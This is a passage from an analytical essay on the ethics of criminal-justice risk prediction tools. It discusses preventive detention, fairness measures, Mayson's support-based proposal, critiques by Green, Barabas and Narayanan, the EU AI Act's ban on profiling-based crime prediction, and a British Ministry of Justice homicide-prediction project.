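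One argument for this view is that the state should treat people as responsible agents, who can choose to obey the law. Narayanan cites the legal theorists Antony Duff and Bernard Harcourt in support of this idea. A court that jails someone because of a forecast treats that choice as already made. The argument is compatible with free choices being predictable. Most drivers will speed on an empty motorway, for example, even though each of them could choose not to. So some people go too far when they call crime risk an incoherent idea on the grounds that everyone is equally able to avoid wrongdoing.

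Another argument is about what people deserve. *Bias In, Bias Out*, by the law professor Sandra Mayson (2019), separates judgments of blame from judgments of risk, noting that a "victim of circumstances may be as risky as a ruthless manipulator". Punishment expresses condemnation, and a probability is not something to condemn, so risk alone cannot justify punishment. Courts can reply that detention before trial is not punishment, as the US Supreme Court did in *United States v. Salerno* (1987) when it upheld preventive detention. Two of the dissenting justices, Marshall and Brennan, called the practice incompatible with fundamental human rights.

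The presumption of innocence supports the critics only on a broad reading. On a narrow reading, it requires only that the prosecution prove guilt at trial, so a bail judge who jails a dangerous defendant does not breach it. On the broad reading, officials must treat people as law-abiding until a court convicts them. Preventive detention breaches that requirement, because no court has convicted the defendant of the alleged crime and the predicted one has not happened.

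The best defence of preventive detention is a comparison with quarantine. Few people object when health officials confine a traveller who has a dangerous infection but has done nothing wrong, so confinement without blame is not always unjust. But a defendant has a choice about offending that the traveller does not have about being infectious. Quarantine should also be as comfortable as officials can make it, which is not true of jail. Narayanan cites a 2024 study by Anderson and co-authors, which compared people's experiences of jail before trial and prison after conviction and found pretrial detention "inextricably punitive".

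These arguments do not depend on race, so they would apply even to a tool with no racial disparity. Mayson notes that it may also be unjust for the state to coerce people because of racial differences in risk if past oppression produced those differences. Equalizing the error rates would not resolve this objection, because the court would still be jailing people for a risk that injustice helped create.

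The arguments are weaker against detaining defendants to keep them from fleeing, because defendants already have a duty to come to court. The arguments don't apply to offering someone a ride to court.

Megan Stevenson and Mayson reached a similar conclusion about jail by weighing harms. They asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of a given crime and spending a given time in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people with a risk that high. For example, suppose someone thinks a month in jail is as bad as being robbed. A court that jails people for a month because they have a 5% chance of committing a robbery in that time must jail 20 people, on average, to prevent one robbery. By this person's measure, the court does 20 times as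 much harm as it prevents. A much better tool could in principle overcome this objection, but not the one about responsibility.

### Longer sentences for higher risk

At sentencing, a court has already found the person guilty, so they deserve some punishment. Slobogin (2021, *Wake Forest Law Review*) defends risk tools on that basis. The law would set a range of sentences that fits what the offender deserves, and an expert parole board would use risk tools to decide how long the person serves within that range. If the range for a burglary is two to five years, a burglar with a low risk score might leave after two years and one with a high score after five.

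Whether this wrongs the second burglar depends on how precisely desert determines a sentence. If the burglary deserves about three years, the second burglar serves two years more than deserved because of a forecast. If any sentence from two to five years is deserved, neither burglar serves too long, but one still serves three years more than the other for the same crime. Collins (2018), in *Punishing Risk*, objects that sentencing by risk encourages judges to consider personal characteristics that have nothing to do with blame. Youth is the hardest case for Slobogin, because it raises the risk score while many people think it reduces blame. Removing racial disparity from the tool would not resolve that conflict.

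### Mayson's proposal to answer risk with support

Mayson would keep prediction but change what courts predict and how they respond to it. She compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate forecast of arrests will give more of them high scores. Leaving out facts linked to race, or adjusting the scores until the error rates match, distorts the reflection. If courts abandoned the tool, judges would still rely on hunches, which are likely to have the same result less visibly.

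She argues that courts should predict serious crime rather than "any arrest", which is easier to measure. If no data fairly represent serious crime, courts have no basis for predicting it, so they have no basis for coercing people because of a prediction. This could rule out many existing tools, since most predict arrests.

Where the data are good enough, Mayson would first use the tool to diagnose inequality. A tool may predict less well for one group because the same recorded fact means something different for that group. Some developers found that past arrests and misdemeanour convictions predicted future risk less well for Black people than for others. This suggests police had been quicker to arrest Black people for similar conduct, which is a reason to change policing. If the tool predicts equally well for each group but their base rates differ, researchers should ask whether the difference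 comes from enforcement, faulty records or actual differences in crime.

The usual response to a high score would then be support, such as help with housing, work, treatment or a suspended driving licence. Courts could also hear cases sooner, so that defendants would have less time to miss a hearing or be arrested again. Courts could still detain the few people who pose an acute threat to an identifiable person.

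Mayson's standard of fairness for such a tool is "predictive honesty". People with the same risk should get the same score, a score should correspond to the same average risk in every group, and the tool should rank people equally well in every group. She rejects equal error rates because they usually require a different threshold for each race, which would put people with the same risk in different categories.

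She also thinks that unequal false positive rates matter less when the people flagged are offered help, and that extra false positives would even be "an asset". This is true only if they want the help and there is enough of it. In a programme with 150 places, each person flagged by mistake takes a place from somebody else.

Mayson answers three objections to her proposal:

- If social conditions produce crime as well as risk, it might seem that nobody should be punished at all. She replies that punishment also has the aims of retribution and condemnation, which can justify some coercion. Managing risk has no aim except good results.
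- Supporting dangerous people may seem naive. She replies that there is very little evidence about which interventions reduce serious crime, and that support is as promising as electronic monitoring.
- Support may seem to coddle criminals. She replies that the state can still punish people for what they have done.

The second reply works against monitoring but is weaker against jail, because jail prevents crimes in the community while it lasts. The exception for acute threats also brings back the original problem, because somebody has to predict who poses such a threat.

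Mayson admits that support is not always delivered in practice. "Focused deterrence" policing is meant to offer services to people at high risk of violence while threatening them with punishment, but the services tend to disappear. Her best counterexample is Supervision to Aid Reentry, a federal court programme in Philadelphia for people leaving prison who have a medium or high risk of violent reoffending. Its judges ask participants what help they need. In the programme, 15% of participants were rearrested or had their parole revoked, compared with 35.8% of similar people outside it. Mayson discloses that she volunteered there. She does not describe a randomised trial, so the participants may already have been more determined to stay out of trouble.

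Mayson's "diagnosis" also differs from the one that Barabas and colleagues wanted. She uses predictions to find where risk and unequal treatment are concentrated, whereas they wanted causal research to find out what would lower the risk. Her method might show that young men in one district have a high risk of arrest, but it would take a trial to learn whether jobs, therapy or less policing would reduce it. The two approaches are fairly compatible. Mayson can recommend support before the trial results arrive because a job offer that achieves nothing does much less harm than a month in jail.

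### Green's doubts about risk tools as reform

A court that buys a risk tool to offer support can later use it for something else. Green (2020) argues in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* that this makes the tools a poor way to reform criminal justice. Green judges them by whether they reduce reliance on prisons, a standard taken from the prison abolition movement.

Green argues that risk tools only move discretion elsewhere, while supporters expect them to replace biased discretion with objective decisions. Officials still decide what counts as risk, how to answer subjective questions about the person, where to set the thresholds and whether to follow the recommendation. After police in New Jersey rearrested several people whom courts had released on gun charges, the attorney general's office pressed the courts to make the tool recommend detention for everyone facing those charges,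 whatever their predicted risk. In 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement changed its tool to recommend detention in every case.

The immigration example shows how little equal error rates guarantee. A tool that recommends detention for everyone has a false positive rate of 100% and a false negative rate of zero in every group, so it satisfies error rate balance. It also satisfies statistical parity.

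Green adds that risk tools direct attention to risky individuals and away from the conditions that make crime more likely, such as poor housing or lack of work. They may also make preventive detention look legitimate. The practice divided the Supreme Court in 1987, and reformers now present it as a modern alternative to cash bail.

These examples are good evidence that a risk tool does not guarantee fewer people in jail. But officials can bend any rule, including one written without statistics, so they do not show that a court would do better without the tool. To show that, Green needs the claim about legitimacy, that making a system look fairer makes deeper reform less likely. Narayanan is sympathetic to this claim but concedes that it is hard to test.

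Green also reads the impossibility theorems as proof that treating everyone by the same rule cannot produce real equality in an unequal society. That may be true, but the theorems do not prove it, because they concern calibration and error rates, and neither measures how equal people's lives are.

### A presumption against predictive optimization

Green's case depends on what criminal justice should become. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) set aside such objections to whole institutions and ask whether the tools do what their developers promise. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then using the prediction to make a decision about that person. A college does this if it admits the applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades, but not if it admits everyone above a certain test score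 or trains a model to copy its admissions officers.

Wang and colleagues found 47 possible examples and examined eight closely, including COMPAS and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. They looked for seven flaws in each. Four are familiar from cases like the hospital algorithm and the conflict over COMPAS: a good prediction may lead to a bad decision, the recorded outcome may not be the one that matters, the data may come from different people or places, and groups with different base rates will have unequal errors. The other three are:

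- Individual lives are hard to predict. Dressel and Farid found that a simple model with two facts about each defendant predicted almost as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.
- People often cannot contest the result. In the Netherlands, a system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused 30,000 parents, many of them because of incorrect data, and the government eventually resigned.
- People change their behaviour to suit the score. An American proposal to give donated kidneys to the patients who would live longest afterwards would have rewarded patients whose kidneys failed young. That was one reason for rejecting it.

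Wang and colleagues report at least partial evidence of every flaw in every tool they examined, and conclude that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate". Developers should have to show that a tool avoids the flaws before anyone uses it, instead of leaving campaigners to prove harm afterwards. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they claim more narrowly that such systems fail on their own terms.

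The evidence is uneven. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, the evidence for all seven flaws is partial or circumstantial, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to company secrecy and a lack of research. Several of the flaws also affect human decisions. A judge may misjudge a stranger, give reasons that are hard to contest, or learn from the wrong outcomes. A presumption against the tools is therefore easier to defend as a rule about who must produce the evidence than as a finding that the alternatives are better.

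"Against Predictive Optimization" demands more evidence for tools that impose burdens than for those that offer opportunities, and more when the consequences are severe, when people cannot go elsewhere, or when the tool is used by a government rather than by most companies. A tool that selects people for jail therefore needs far more justification than one that selects people for travel advertisements. But a developer who somehow fixed all seven flaws the paper identifies would meet its standard and still have no answer to someone who thinks it wrong to jail people for crimes they have not committed.

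Their alternatives include simpler models, more generous services, public categories and partial lotteries, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has the same chance. They accept that a lottery may be unsuitable for bail. The case for categories is clearest in their invented state of West Dakota, which replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk. Families can no longer plan for when a child will drive, some move to richer neighbourhoods to improve the score, and teenagers who fail cannot find out why. A minimum age is also a crude prediction, since it holds back careful 15-year-olds, but everyone knows the rule and nobody can get around it by moving house.

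### Fairness as a category error

Narayanan, who co-wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, now doubts that fairness is a property of algorithms at all. In a 2025 essay, a chapter for a book published in 2026, Narayanan argues that a tool's statistics are only loosely connected to what happens to people, and calls it "effectively a category error" to ask whether the algorithm alone is fair. Anyone who wants to know whether decisions are fair has to study the whole institution, including its officials, its appeals process and the people it decides about.

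Hiring software is the main example. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent test of whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists added a bookshelf to the background of a video interview, one product gave the same candidate a much higher score. Software that scored candidates at random would, on average, have equal error rates for men and women, but it would still make people perform for a machine to no purpose. Narayanan calls making such products fair "a bandage for a bandage", because employers use them to cover up a hiring process that does not work.

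This goes further than the view that fairness is a property of a prediction and a decision rule together, because two courts with the same scores and thresholds may offer very different chances to correct a mistake. But "category error" is too strong, because in the hospital case the score ranked Black patients below equally sick white patients, and changing the predicted outcome was the right remedy. Narayanan allows for this by accepting fairness measures as diagnostics, which can help detect discrimination but should not be treated as conditions a system must satisfy.

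Narayanan also thinks that scholars cannot decide how much disparity is acceptable. In 2016, Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost, and white people were more than twice as likely as Black people to live in those areas. People can devise a measure of fairness to support almost any view of what Amazon owed the neighbourhoods it left out. Narayanan would leave that choice to democratic politics, which seems right for public institutions, though a majority may care little about how courts treat defendants.

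### Barabas on refusing the work

In 2018, Barabas and colleagues wanted researchers to help courts find interventions that work. Barabas is much less willing to help in a later paper. *Refusal in Data Ethics* (Barabas, 2022) describes three mistakes researchers make when they work on criminal justice: trying to prove harm with data, accepting accounts of people that focus on their deficiencies, and improving systems that do harm.

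A project that Barabas's team turned down shows the change most clearly. A state official suggested that the team use court data to measure how electronic monitoring affects people before trial. James Kilgore, a researcher who campaigns against monitoring, advised against the project. He pointed to a well-known study that had matched people on 122 recorded characteristics but had no data on their jobs, their housing or the strictness of the officers supervising them. This appears to be the Florida study that Barabas and colleagues had used in 2018 as an example of causal inference. Barabas's team declined because it feared that a study limited to court records would hide the harm of monitoring.

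Barabas also criticizes an experimental trial of whether having a lawyer at the first hearing helps people get out of jail. James Greiner, whom Barabas and colleagues had cited in support of such trials, directed the laboratory that launched it in 2020. At the time, campaigners were calling for courts to empty the jails because of Covid-19, and critics at Harvard Law School argued that the evidence already existed. In the essay *Beyond Bias*, Barabas calls for an "abolitionist understanding" of the system the tools serve.

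This criticism applies to supportive uses too. Barabas warns that the language of care can help policing and punishment spread into schools, hospitals and finance through the data those institutions collect. A health service that shares patients' records with police to prevent violence may give patients a reason to stay away.

Refusing a study has a drawback, however, because courts can keep using electronic monitoring whether or not anyone evaluates it, and a finding that it does nothing would have helped Kilgore's campaign. Barabas replies that such findings have rarely led to accountability, especially when the people harmed are Black or Indigenous. Even so, the strongest reason for declining this project was the poor data. A study that recorded people's jobs and housing, and asked them what monitoring was like, would fix much of that problem.

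### Whether refusing the tool changes the practice

In August 2018, more than 100 civil rights organisations opposed the use of risk tools before trial. Defenders of the tools answer such objections by pointing out that judges predict risk anyway. Mayson shares many of the organisations' concerns but thinks that relying on judges' own predictions, the usual alternative, is worse, because judges consider the same criminal records, may add biases of their own, and cannot always explain their conclusions. She cites a 2016 review that found structured assessments more accurate and reliable than unstructured ones. Green (2018) quotes a 2017 statement by several criminal defence organisations that also supported the tools, arguing that concerns about racial bias should guide their use, not deter it.

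Comparing a risk prediction tool with judges' own judgment is a strong reply to critics who would remove the tool and change nothing else, but a weak one to critics who would stop courts from jailing people for predicted crimes. Suppose judges in a county jail 300 of every 1,000 defendants as dangerous when they rely on their own judgment, and 250 when they use a tool. Defenders favor the tool because 250 is lower than 300. But a new law that allowed detention only for people who had already broken a condition of release might reduce the number to 60, and critics compare both figures with that.

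Mayson thinks that a general retreat from managing risk is very unlikely. If she is right, a county may have to choose between jailing 300 people without the tool and 250 with it. But the tool does not always lower the number. In Dane County, showing judges the scores hardly changed how often they imposed cash bail. Mayson also acknowledges that the evidence for the tools' greater accuracy is not conclusive. A county that justifies the tool by pointing to judges' failings should therefore have to show that its own judges do better with it.

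Another defence is that scores and error rates expose injustice. ProPublica could compare thousands of COMPAS scores with later arrests, which would be impossible with unrecorded hunches. Narayanan credits such scrutiny with some real changes. Amazon dropped a tool for screening job applicants that was biased against women, and British police changed one that seemed likely to flag too many people from poor neighbourhoods.

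This is a good reason to calculate the measures, but not to use the scores in decisions. Researchers can run a tool on old court records to look for unequal treatment, as Mayson's diagnosis requires, without showing judges the scores.

### The European ban and a British dispute

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits and characteristics to predict a person's risk of committing a crime. According to the Act's preamble, the presumption of innocence means that authorities should judge people by their actual behaviour, not by predictions from facts such as their nationality, number of children, debts or type of car.

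The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, predictions about places also generally fall outside the ban, unless police use them to assess individuals. A forecast of burglaries in a district would usually be lawful, but police could not rate a man as a likely burglar simply because he lives there.

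Because of the word "solely", the ban does not cover tools that assess the risk of offending or reoffending on a wider basis. The Act regulates these as high-risk systems instead. A tool that combined a defendant's age and address with verified facts about earlier crimes might well be lawful. Someone who objects to precrime would still object to it, because the defendant has already answered for the earlier crimes and has not committed the next one. In one respect, the ban is broader than that objection, because it applies to the prediction whatever the authority means to do with it. A city that profiled teenagers to offer them mentors could not use its good intentions as a defence.

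Britain is outside the EU and has no equivalent ban. In April 2025, the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice project to predict which people would kill. The ministry first called it the Homicide Prediction Project and later renamed it Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment. The ministry described it as research into whether more data could improve existing assessments of people on probation. Statewatch said the data would cover people with no convictions, and would also include details of self-harm and of domestic abuse that people had suffered. The ministry said it used only data about people with convictions.

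If the project remains research, nobody will go to prison because of its scores. But probation officers in England and Wales already use risk scores to decide how closely to supervise people, and they could use an improved score for the same purpose. Using data about self-harm or abuse would raise a further problem, even if it made the predictions more accurate and equally accurate for every group. People who told the police or a doctor about such things were usually asking for help, and what they said could later become a reason to supervise them more closely.
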